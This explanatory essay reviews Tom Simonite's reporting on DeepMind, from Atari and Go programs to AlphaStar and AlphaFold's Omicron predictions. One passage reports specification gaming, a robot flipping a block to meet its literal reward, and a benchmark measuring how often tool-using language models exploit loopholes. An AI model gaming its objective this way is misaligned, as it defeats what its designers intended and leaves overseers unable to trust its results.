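# Tom Simonite's reporting on DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

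## The 2014 profile of Demis Hassabis

Tom Simonite is a technology journalist who covered the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis for MIT Technology Review and later for WIRED. He started out at New Scientist and became MIT Technology Review's San Francisco bureau chief. He joined WIRED in June 2017 as a senior writer on AI and moved to editing in July 2022 (Roush, *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*, 2022). The Washington Post hired him in 2024 (Roush, *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*, 2024). He now edits technology coverage for the Post from San Francisco, according to his biography on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Tom Simonite* page.

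Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can learn and do most intellectual tasks rather than one narrow task. The company raised £2 million in early funding, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation by the magazine 1843. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, The Spectator's 2026 review of a book about Hassabis, describes a bidding war for DeepMind between Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and let Hassabis keep the company in London. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

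The Spectator's reviewer thinks DeepMind had "not done anything of note" when Google bought it. That seems unfair, because a month earlier it had published the work that Simonite treats in his profile as the prelude to the deal.

### The Atari system

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a program that learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, from the screen image and the score. The program combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that determine its output for a given input; training changes the weights little by little until the outputs improve. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. In an interview reposted in St. Cloud State University's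 *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015), Hassabis said the two were equally important and that a lot of DeepMind's work so far had gone into combining them.

The combination had a poor reputation. A backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had used it to learn to play at a superhuman level about twenty years earlier, but attempts to do the same in chess, Go and checkers had been less successful. Researchers had also shown that the estimates in such a system could grow without limit, so most researchers used simpler mathematics and hand-designed visual features. DeepMind's program had no hand-designed features, so it had to learn that some of the pixels were a ball.

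The program worked in a loop. It took the last four frames of the game (a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving), converted them to grey and shrank them to 84 by 84 pixels. From those pixels, the network calculated a number for each legal action, of which there were between 4 and 18 depending on the game. Each number estimated the total future reward if the program took that action now and played well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The program usually took the action with the highest number, but sometimes moved at random to find better actions. All its moves were random at the start of training, and one in ten was random after a million frames. An emulator, a software copy of the console, carried out the action and returned a new picture and any change in the score, which served as the reward.

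The learning happens when the program compares what it expected with what it got. It computes a target for the action it has just taken:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $Q(s', a')$ is the network's value for action $a'$ on the next screen $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks future rewards. Suppose the game is Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the network's value for "left" on the current screen is 2.0. The program moves left, a brick breaks, and the reward is 1. On the next screen the network's values are 1.5 for left, 3.0 for right and 2.0 for staying put. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the old estimate was 1.7 below it. One bounce may have been luck, so the program closes only part of the gap. If it closes a tenth, the new value for "left" is 2.17.

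The correction then travels backwards. Take the screen just before this one, where no brick broke and the reward was 0. If left is still the best move on the screen that follows, the target for the earlier move rises from 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 to 0.9 × 2.17, or about 1.95. After enough play, moves that set up a broken brick many steps later acquire a value of their own. (A real network has no table of values to edit. The program adjusts the weights so as to shrink the squared error, and its estimates for similar-looking screens shift as well.)

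Consecutive frames are nearly identical, which makes them bad training material. Worse, if the network's current strategy is mostly to move left, almost all of its new experience comes from the left of the screen, and it can get stuck there. DeepMind addressed these problems with experience replay, in which the program stored the last million frames and trained on random batches of 32 moments from that store. Scores also vary widely between games, so during training every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. This meant that training no longer distinguished large rewards from small ones, but it let DeepMind use the same settings for all seven games, except for how often the program sampled the screen. It sampled every fourth frame, except in Space Invaders, where the blinking lasers were invisible at that interval and the researchers switched to every third.

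These are the average scores Mnih and colleagues reported. The last column converts them to a scale DeepMind used in 2015, where random play is 0% and the human player is 100%.

| Game | Random play | DeepMind's program | Human expert | Program on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
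| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The program beat the expert at three games, and the expert had spent only about two hours on each. The paper calls Beam Rider "close to human performance", which overstates a result of 53%. The program fell far short of the expert on the bottom three games, which the researchers said need a strategy that extends over a long stretch of play. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says the program reached human-level play in six games, but six is the number in which it beat all earlier software.

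### "Google's Intelligence Designer"

Simonite's profile of Hassabis appeared in MIT Technology Review in December 2014, and Climateer Invest's blog post *DeepMind* (2014) reprinted its opening on 3 December. According to the profile, Google bought DeepMind shortly after a demonstration of software that taught itself to play classic video games "to a super-human level". The software's results on Breakout and Pong fit that description well enough, but its results on Seaquest do not.

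The price in the article is a reported 400 million pounds, "$650 million at the time", but the line under the headline has $628 million. The exchange rate probably accounts for the difference, since £400 million is $628 million at $1.57 to the pound and $650 million at about $1.63. Gibney (2015), in *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, converted the same £400 million to $617 million. Because the dollar figures vary, the sterling figure is the better one to use.

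Hassabis was 38 at the time of the profile. He started playing chess at four, and according to the profile, his success led him at eight to wonder how the brain learns to master complex tasks and whether computers could do the same, questions that stayed with him. He finished school two years early and went to work for the games designer Peter Molyneux. At 17 he led development of Theme Park, a simulation game released in 1994. He then earned a computer science degree at Cambridge and started his own games company in 1998, but running it left him little time for his childhood questions. In 2005 he began a PhD in neuroscience at University College London. He had not taken biology in high school, and told Simonite he used to joke that all he knew about the brain was "that it was in the skull".

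He studied the hippocampus there, which the brain relies on for memory and navigation. He chose functions for which computer science had no very good algorithms, hoping to find some in real brains. The journal *Science* listed his research connecting memory with imagination among its ten breakthroughs of 2007, according to the biography on the *Demis Hassabis* page of CBMM, a research centre at MIT.

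It is harder to say whether DeepMind got an algorithm from research on the hippocampus. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, called experience replay "neurobiologically inspired" and compared it to the way the hippocampus rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest and sleep. Replay mattered, since the program performed much worse without it. But Mnih and colleagues took the technique from a 1993 report on reinforcement learning for robots, published twelve years before Hassabis began his PhD. Neuroscience may have given DeepMind a reason to use this existing method.

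Hassabis told Simonite that AI "will really accelerate progress in solving disease" and other problems on which people were making slow headway. The Atari results had no direct bearing on medicine, but a program that can learn from raw pixels, without an expert telling it what to look for, might also learn from other kinds of raw data. Kumaran and Hassabis made this case explicitly two months after the profile, using climate science, physics, medicine and genomics as examples.

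Hassabis was much less forthcoming when asked about applications. Simonite suggested that he might be being coy, or that DeepMind's researchers might still be at an early stage in working out how to advance their software. The second explanation seems more likely. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on one Atari game could not play another one well, so DeepMind probably had little of a product to hide. By February 2015, Kumaran and Hassabis were willing to describe a possible product, a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe on request, but they gave no date for it.

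### The ethics board

In the profile's most quoted passage, Simonite reported that Hassabis was setting up an ethics board inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. Simonite called this "one strong indicator" that Hassabis expected swift progress toward a powerful new form of AI. Hassabis laughed and said that DeepMind was "still playing Atari games currently", then added, "But we are on the first rungs of the ladder."

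Other outlets picked out the parts of the profile that suited their readers. Climateer Invest, which writes for investors, reprinted the price and Hassabis's life story but ended its excerpt before the ethics board. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* focused on the board and changed Simonite's "possible downsides" to "dangers". The writer found it chilling that people like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were afraid of AI, and slightly reassuring that Google was thinking about the implications.

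The press had known about the board since the sale ten months earlier, and had described it as one of DeepMind's terms. Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?* reported that DeepMind had stipulated a review board to oversee the safety of the technology and that Google had agreed. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered what could worry a company enough to insist on a board, and whether it was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

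This history makes the board a weaker indicator than Simonite took it for. A start-up has very little leverage over its buyer once it signs the contract, so if DeepMind's founders wanted any say in how Google would use their work, the sale was the time to ask for it, whether they expected AGI in ten years or in fifty. They also didn't need to believe the danger was close, because a small chance of something very bad is enough reason to take a precaution. And the pressure for the board may have come mainly from Suleyman rather than Hassabis. *Book review*, a 2026 LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Suleyman as the keenest of the company's leaders to push Google into agreeing to it.

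Part of Simonite's reading holds up. The founders would hardly have used bargaining power to get a board to oversee AGI (neither company would name its members) if they had thought AGI was centuries away. They presumably thought it could arrive while the board still mattered, but that is much weaker than expecting swift progress.

Hassabis gave his own timescale in February 2015, when DeepMind published a larger version of the Atari work in Nature. He said in Popular Science's *Google’s New AI Plays Atari Games As Well As You Can* that general-purpose machines were "many decades off", and he used the image of the ladder again. A chief executive has reasons to sound calm about an alarming subject, so the remark does not prove what he believed in private. But it is more direct evidence than the ethics board, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Progress in games did turn out to be quick,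 and a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players fifteen months after the profile, but Simonite could not have predicted that from the ethics board.

The Nature results give an idea of how far DeepMind had progressed by then. The program now played 49 games, still with the same network design and settings for all of them, and Kumaran and Hassabis reported that it beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43. In Breakout it discovered that it could dig a tunnel through one end of the wall and let the ball knock out bricks from behind. According to The Journal's *Google has taught its AI how to beat humans at video games*, the program performed better than humans on 22 games, worse on 20 and equally well on the rest. Ms. Pac-Man was among the failures. The program saw only the last four frames, about a fifteenth of a second, and could not plan a route even a few seconds ahead.

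## Go, chess and StarCraft, 2016 to 2019

In March 2016 a DeepMind program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles at the board game Go, by four games to one. MIT Technology Review published Simonite's "How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence" the same month. The article opens by describing the virtual corridors Hassabis was using to train programs, which were gloomy and padded, with floral wallpaper on the ceiling. Angela Guess quoted the passage for the website Dataversity. Hassabis now led about 200 computer scientists and neuroscientists, and he described their work as the Apollo program of artificial intelligence. Unlike NASA, which knew exactly what would count as success, DeepMind had to choose its own milestones, and most of them were games.

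Labyrinth was a 3-D environment that DeepMind built on an open-source clone of the shooting game Quake. According to the extracts in ArnoldIT's *Google DeepMind AI Project Makes Progress* (2016), a program had 60 seconds to explore a randomly generated maze and won points for collecting apples or finding an exit. This is harder than most Atari games because the exit is usually out of sight, so the program has to remember where it has been. Hassabis told Simonite that an intelligent system had to act in the world as well as observe it. He expected Labyrinth to be useful for a couple of years, and DeepMind was also considering StarCraft and poker.

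The article also returned to the ethics board. According to the passage, reprinted in the blog post *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence (Technology Review)* (2016), the board consisted of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, whom Hassabis would probably name "shortly". He said DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice to plan experiments, because they were "nowhere near anything we would be worried about". He said this in the month of his greatest success so far, which is one more reason to doubt that having the board meant he expected a powerful new form of AI soon.

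### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo still calculated where different moves might lead, but it used neural networks to decide which lines of play were worth exploring. ArnoldIT was partly right to see the win over Lee as progress beyond that older strategy.

AlphaGo had two neural networks. The policy network, which suggested moves, first learned to predict human players' moves from amateur games (160,000 of them, according to Simonite's October 2017 WIRED story). It then improved through self-play, in which a program learns from games against versions of itself. The value network predicted the winner from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with search, simulating possible future moves before choosing one. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network evaluated the resulting positions with help from "rollouts", fast simulated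 games played to the end.

Simonite's story was about the successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) described a search without rollouts and a single network that did both jobs, taking in the positions of the stones and producing a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. The network's weights were random at first, so its early games were nonsense.

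The search made those games useful. Before each move the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. In each simulation it started from the current board and repeatedly chose the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reached a position it had not yet examined. $Q$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations had reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search had tried it. $U$ is therefore a bonus for promising moves that the search has neglected.

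In a simplified example, values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the multiplier in the bonus is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.6, five visits and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.6/6 = 0.60. Move B has a probability of 0.3, one visit and a value of 0.48, so its total is 0.48 + 0.3/2 = 0.63. The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average. If the new position is worth only 0.30, B's average drops to 0.39 and its total to 0.49, and the search goes back to A. After all the simulations, the program favours the move it visited most.

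These choices are usually much better than the network's first guesses, so the program can use them as lessons. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the network to shrink this error:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the network's forecast $v$ with the actual result $z$. The second penalises the network for giving a low probability $p$ to moves the search favoured, as recorded in $\pi$. The third keeps the weights $\theta$ small so that the network does not just memorise its games. If the search spent 70% of its visits on a move to which the network had given a 40% probability, training raises that probability. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

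Simonite's story cited 29 million games of self-play and a 100–0 win over the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, but these figures come from different training runs. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 after three days and 4.9 million games. The 29 million games come from a second run, which used a larger network and lasted about 40 days. The program from that run beat AlphaGo Master, a later and much stronger version than the one that beat Lee, 89–11.

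AlphaGo Master is also the best evidence of how much the program gained by learning without human data. It used almost the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but learned partly from human games. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time, the version that beat Lee scored 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. So more than three-quarters of the improvement came while the program still used human data. Much of it came from network design. In a separate test, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

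The stronger argument for starting from scratch is that most problems have no library of expert games. Silver and Hassabis both made this argument. Hassabis was already talking about proteins in Simonite's story, which also covered DeepMind's losses and revenue.

In the story, Martin Müller, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who works on Go programs, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero still needed search. When the researchers switched off the search and let the network play its first choice, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. That is still very good for a program that does not look ahead at all, but it would have almost no chance against the version that played Lee, let alone against AlphaGo Zero with search. The network also learned from search during training, so it would not have existed without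 it.

### AlphaZero

Two months later Simonite reported that DeepMind had extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The new program, AlphaZero, needed four hours to reach the top level at chess, two at shogi and eight at Go, using 5,000 of Google's own AI chips.

In Go, AlphaZero took eight hours to pass the older version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The story mistakenly said it had passed AlphaGo Zero at that point. AlphaZero later beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, but only by 60 games to 40.

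| Game | Program overtaken in training | Time needed | Opponent in the final match | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60, 0, 40 |

The four hours AlphaZero spent learning chess understate the computation involved. It played its practice games on 5,000 chips, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to play them. Another 64 chips trained the network. But AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because the network directed its search to the few most promising lines of play.

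DeepMind had to remove some Go-specific shortcuts for AlphaZero to play chess. A Go position is equivalent after a rotation or reflection, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward. Chess also has draws, so AlphaZero estimated the expected result instead of the probability of winning.

According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a program could be both general and strong. Only the learning method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game and the copy that played chess could not play Go. The method also depended on a perfect simulator. AlphaZero could look ahead because the rules determined exactly which board would follow each move and both players could see everything on it, conditions that hardly anything outside board games meets.

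### StarCraft

StarCraft was a sensible next choice for this reason. Players gather resources, build an army and fight in real time, but see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to guess what the opponent is doing elsewhere. Each player controls one of three human or alien races, each with its own units and strengths.

In August 2017 DeepMind published tools for training StarCraft II programs, along with early results that were far from mastery. WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* (2017) includes a forecast by David Churchill, a professor at Memorial University of Newfoundland who had advised DeepMind on the tools. He guessed that a StarCraft program would be able to beat a human in five years, and noted that many experts had said something similar about Go just before AlphaGo.

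Sixteen months later, on 19 December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional known as MaNa, 5–0. It had already beaten his team-mate Dario Wünsch by the same score. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and Simonite covered them for WIRED. Churchill presumably meant a strong professional. If so, his guess was more than three years too long, and he was right to warn about such guesses.

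Simonite cautioned that AlphaStar could play only one race and could view the whole map. AlphaStar could not see hidden enemy units, but it received information about every visible unit at once, while a human has to move a camera and can attend to only one area at a time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the laboratory's January announcement, contains other reasons for caution. AlphaStar trained on a single map and only for games between two Protoss players. It averaged 277 actions a minute to Komincz's 390, but its actions may have been more precise, and its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either professional's. DeepMind also used a different agent for each game, so Komincz could not study one opponent and adjust.

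Komincz then won a live exhibition game against a version that had to use the camera. DeepMind still concluded that AlphaStar had won the earlier matches through better decisions, not through its interface or speed. That conclusion was too confident, because DeepMind had no win against a professional under the fairer conditions. The live game does not settle the matter either way, since the losing version was a prototype with seven days of training.

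Much better evidence came that summer, when AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official European servers, using a camera, a limit of 22 actions every five seconds and all three races. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that AlphaStar won 61 of its last 90 games and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. This resolved Simonite's first caveat and most of his second. AlphaStar still received a list of the units it could see across the map, but the game now withheld some details of enemy units outside the camera view. AlphaStar also used a separate network for each race, according to Google DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019).

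DeepMind considered the StarCraft challenge complete, but Churchill disagreed. In Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, he called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program to date but said it was "not yet even close" to a world champion and was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before. The test on the servers could not rule out that vulnerability, because it did not measure how AlphaStar would do if the same people played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

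DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league of agents because ordinary self-play works badly in StarCraft, where strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that learns to beat its latest version may lose the ability to beat an older one. The league's main agents were trained to beat all the others. Some "exploiter" agents were trained to find flaws in the main agents, and others to find flaws in the whole league, which the main agents then had to fix. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

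Human games mattered even more. AlphaStar began by imitating nearly a million of them, and imitation alone put it above 84% of players. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalized it for straying too far from its imitation of people. When Vinyals and colleagues removed human data in their smaller experiment, the rating fell to 149, below the 418 of the "very easy" opponent that comes with the game, because random experimentation almost never produces a sensible plan thousands of actions long. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops also does worse when it first tries aircraft, so it gives them up before learning to use them.

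AlphaGo Zero's success at Go suggested that a program could do without human examples. Two years later, DeepMind still relied on them to train AlphaStar for StarCraft, a messier problem.

### Narrow and general ability

Go and StarCraft are easier than most real work in one respect, because winning is simple to define. Simonite's "When Bots Teach Themselves to Cheat" (August 2018) covered what can happen when a goal is harder to define. Researchers call it specification gaming when a program meets its literal goal without doing what its designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down instead of stacking it. The problem persists in some language models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*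 (2026), models with access to tools exploited loopholes at rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Simonite's most consistent judgement in these years, and a correct one, was that DeepMind's systems were narrow and could not plan everyday tasks. AlphaZero needed a separate copy for each board game, and AlphaStar needed a separate network for each race in StarCraft. Neither could have planned a holiday, because nobody supplies the rules in advance and the traveller may not have said what a good result would be.

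Hassabis suggested a trip planner as a possible product in 2015, so holiday planning is a fair test. In the TravelPlanner test, a program searches travel databases and writes a plan for several days that must satisfy a list of constraints. *TREK* (2026) reports that an early agent built on the language model GPT-4 Turbo succeeded only 0.6% of the time. By December 2025, *TriFlow* (2025) reported a success rate of 91.1% on the test's 180 validation tasks, at an average of 23 seconds each. Its success rate on the hardest tasks was 80%. It used GPT-4o, a general language model with no special training for travel, and divided the work into finding information, planning and checking.

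The claim that software cannot plan everyday tasks is therefore out of date, though AI agents are less good at planning for a particular person. *Trip+* (2026) tested them in longer conversations, in which travellers changed their minds or events forced a new plan, and simulated how tired or rushed each traveller would feel. The agents often produced workable trips that strayed from what the traveller had asked for or did not suit them, which is a much smaller failing than the one Simonite described.

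It is less clear how much of this progress to credit to DeepMind's work on games. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote that the latest versions of Gemini, Google's general AI model, use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that he expects search and planning to be critical for AGI. But the general ability first came from language models that learned from enormous quantities of human writing. This is closer to the observing that Hassabis called insufficient in 2016 than to running around a maze. He was right in the sense that laboratories now add a great deal of reinforcement learning afterwards. AlphaStar is the DeepMind program that most resembles this approach, because it imitated people before learning from winning and losing.

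## AlphaFold and the Omicron variant, 2020 to 2022

In Simonite's October 2017 story about AlphaGo Zero, Hassabis suggested that its methods might suit protein folding. He had been interested in the problem since at least the Lee Sedol match. Fortune (2020) reports that during a walk around that time, a documentary crew recorded him telling David Silver, the leader of the AlphaGo team, "I am sure we can do that now."

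DeepMind succeeded in predicting protein structures in 2020 with AlphaFold, a program that learned from more than 100,000 known structures instead of through self-play. Simonite described an early use of AlphaFold in *This AI Software Nearly Predicted Omicron's Tricky Structure*, which WIRED published in January 2022.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that determines what it does. The order of the amino acids is easy to read from genes, but measuring the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, wrote that around 100,000 proteins had a measured structure, out of billions of known sequences. Protein structure prediction computes the shape from the sequence.

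Self-play was a poor fit for this problem, which has no rules like Go's to decide who won. The nearest equivalent would be a physical simulation that scores each candidate shape, but such simulations take too much computation and are not accurate enough, even for moderately sized proteins. Biologists did have a large public archive of known protein structures, the Protein Data Bank.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

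AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts by collecting related sequences, such as versions of the same protein from other species. It lines them up in a grid with one row per sequence and one column per position. Suppose most sequences have a positive charge at position 20 and a negative charge at position 75, but in a few both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch, since opposite charges attract and a change in one would need a matching change in the other. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun using such correlations by around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not be accurate enough.

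The neural network works on this grid together with a table that has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Information passes between the grid and the table in each of 48 successive blocks. The network also relies on distances being consistent. If amino acid A is 5 angstroms from B, and B is 6 angstroms from C, then A and C are at most 11 angstroms apart. (An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 angstroms wide.) So the network updates the entry for each pair using the entries that connect both members to a third amino acid.

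The next stage builds the shape. It starts with all the amino acids at the same point and repeatedly shifts and rotates each one. AlphaFold then feeds the result back into the network and repeats the whole process, for four passes in all. It also estimates how reliable its answer is for each amino acid.

During training, the program lined up its predicted structure with the measured one on each amino acid in turn, and checked how far every atom was from its true position. Up to a constant, the main error was

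$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(d_{ki},\,10)$$

where $d_{ki}$ is the distance in angstroms between the predicted and true positions of atom $i$ when the structures are aligned on amino acid $k$. An atom that is 3 angstroms out adds 3 to the sum, but one that is 40 angstroms out adds only 10, so a badly misplaced section does not swamp everything else.

One part of the training loosely resembled self-play. DeepMind used a trained network to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably, but the network could already reach high accuracy without it. Unlike the result of a game of Go, a confident prediction can still be wrong.

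In March 2026 Google DeepMind traced AlphaFold back to AlphaGo's success in navigating the "massive search space" of a Go board. The connection is loose, because AlphaFold 2 has nothing like AlphaGo's search through possible moves. There is a closer connection through people, since Silver and Oriol Vinyals, who worked on AlphaStar, both co-authored the AlphaFold paper.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in which entrants predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 angstroms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. According to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), AlphaFold scored above 90 out of 100 on about two-thirds of the proteins. The system from David Baker's laboratory at the University of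 Washington came a distant second.

Simonite wrote that John Moult, the contest's co-founder, had declared the problem solved. An article reposted by Portside gives Moult's wording as "in some sense the problem is solved". The qualification was fair, since Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold's accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences. It was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

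### The dispute over openness

DeepMind described AlphaFold 2 in a brief presentation on 1 December 2020. The company promised a full paper and access to the software but said little else. Baker complained to WIRED that his field had seen a major advance but "you can't build on it". His colleague Minkyung Baek said she felt as if she had lost her job.

Baker's group used the clues DeepMind had given to design its own program, RoseTTAFold, and released it as open-source software in June 2021. It was less powerful than AlphaFold but could compute a structure in as little as ten minutes on a gaming computer, according to the University of Washington's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*. DeepMind published its method and released AlphaFold the following month. It had promised to do both in December, so the competition probably did no more than speed it up, although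 the order of events in Simonite's article might suggest that RoseTTAFold forced it to act.

Simonite wrote that DeepMind released AlphaFold "for anyone to use". That was true, but Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* points out that DeepMind withheld the training code and some of the training data needed to rebuild it. A project called OpenFold started in 2021 to make this kind of material freely available.

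The dispute resumed in May 2024, when Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the program's code. DeepMind offered a detailed description and a free server for non-commercial work. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024) covered the backlash, including the argument that journals should ensure that science is reproducible "regardless of who the authors are". This time DeepMind openly gave a commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI science, said in an interview quoted by ASBMB, a society of biochemists, that the company also had to protect the drug-discovery business of its spin-off Isomorphic Labs.

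In October 2024 Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction, sharing it with Baker. The next month Google DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) announced in *Addendum*.

### Predicting Omicron's spike

The coronavirus uses its spike protein to attach to human cells, and most vaccines teach the body to recognise that protein. Omicron had 37 mutations in its spike. Fifteen were in the receptor-binding domain, which binds to a human protein called ACE2 and is the main target of the antibodies that block infection.

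The World Health Organization named the Omicron variant on 26 November 2021. That day Colby Ford, a computational genomics researcher at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, ran its sequence through free prediction software and had a first result in about an hour. The next day Sriram Subramaniam at the University of British Columbia ordered samples of Omicron genes to measure the spike protein with an electron microscope. His laboratory published the measured structure on 21 December. Ford calculated that the central atoms in one of his two predictions were off by around half an angstrom, about the radius of a hydrogen atom.

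That figure is not in Ford's paper in Frontiers in Virology. Ford, Jacob Machado and Janies submitted the paper, *Predictions of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Variant* (2022), on 6 December, two weeks before Subramaniam's laboratory published. It also suggests a narrower achievement than the WIRED headline does. Ford predicted the structure of only the receptor-binding domain, 223 of the spike's more than 1,200 amino acids, and his two predictions differed. AlphaFold's structure was almost the same as the original virus's, while RoseTTAFold's was very different.

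AlphaFold's prediction was almost certainly the more accurate one, although Simonite did not say which was. In *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant*, the paper from Subramaniam's laboratory, Mannar, Saville and colleagues (2022) found that the spike's overall organisation was similar to that of earlier strains.

But if the shape barely changed, someone who submitted the known structure of the original virus as a prediction for Omicron might also have been accurate to about half an angstrom. Neither Simonite nor Ford's paper made that comparison, so the result is weak evidence that AlphaFold predicted the effects of the mutations. Ford had the same doubt when he posted his first result, which came from AlphaFold alone. In UNC Charlotte's *Protein Structure Prediction of the Omicron Variant*, he wrote that the program might have relied too heavily on a known relative, or "maybe it's actually right.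 Who knows?" He added RoseTTAFold after DeepMind staff gave him feedback on using AlphaFold for single mutations.

Ford's team also studied the more useful question of how the mutations would affect antibodies. They took four antibodies from people who had caught the virus and used docking software, which estimates how molecules fit together, to attach them to each predicted structure. The table shows how much contact area each antibody lost compared with the original strain.

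| Antibody | Loss with AlphaFold's structure | Loss with RoseTTAFold's structure |
|---|---|---|
| C105 | 5% | 36% |
| CC12.1 | 7% | 43% |
| CC12.3 | 3% | 43% |
| CV30 | 20% | 35% |

AlphaFold's results showed no statistically significant change in binding, while RoseTTAFold's implied a serious loss. Ford and colleagues concluded that Omicron would weaken existing antibodies but not escape them completely. Fortune (2022) reported that laboratory experiments confirmed this weeks later.

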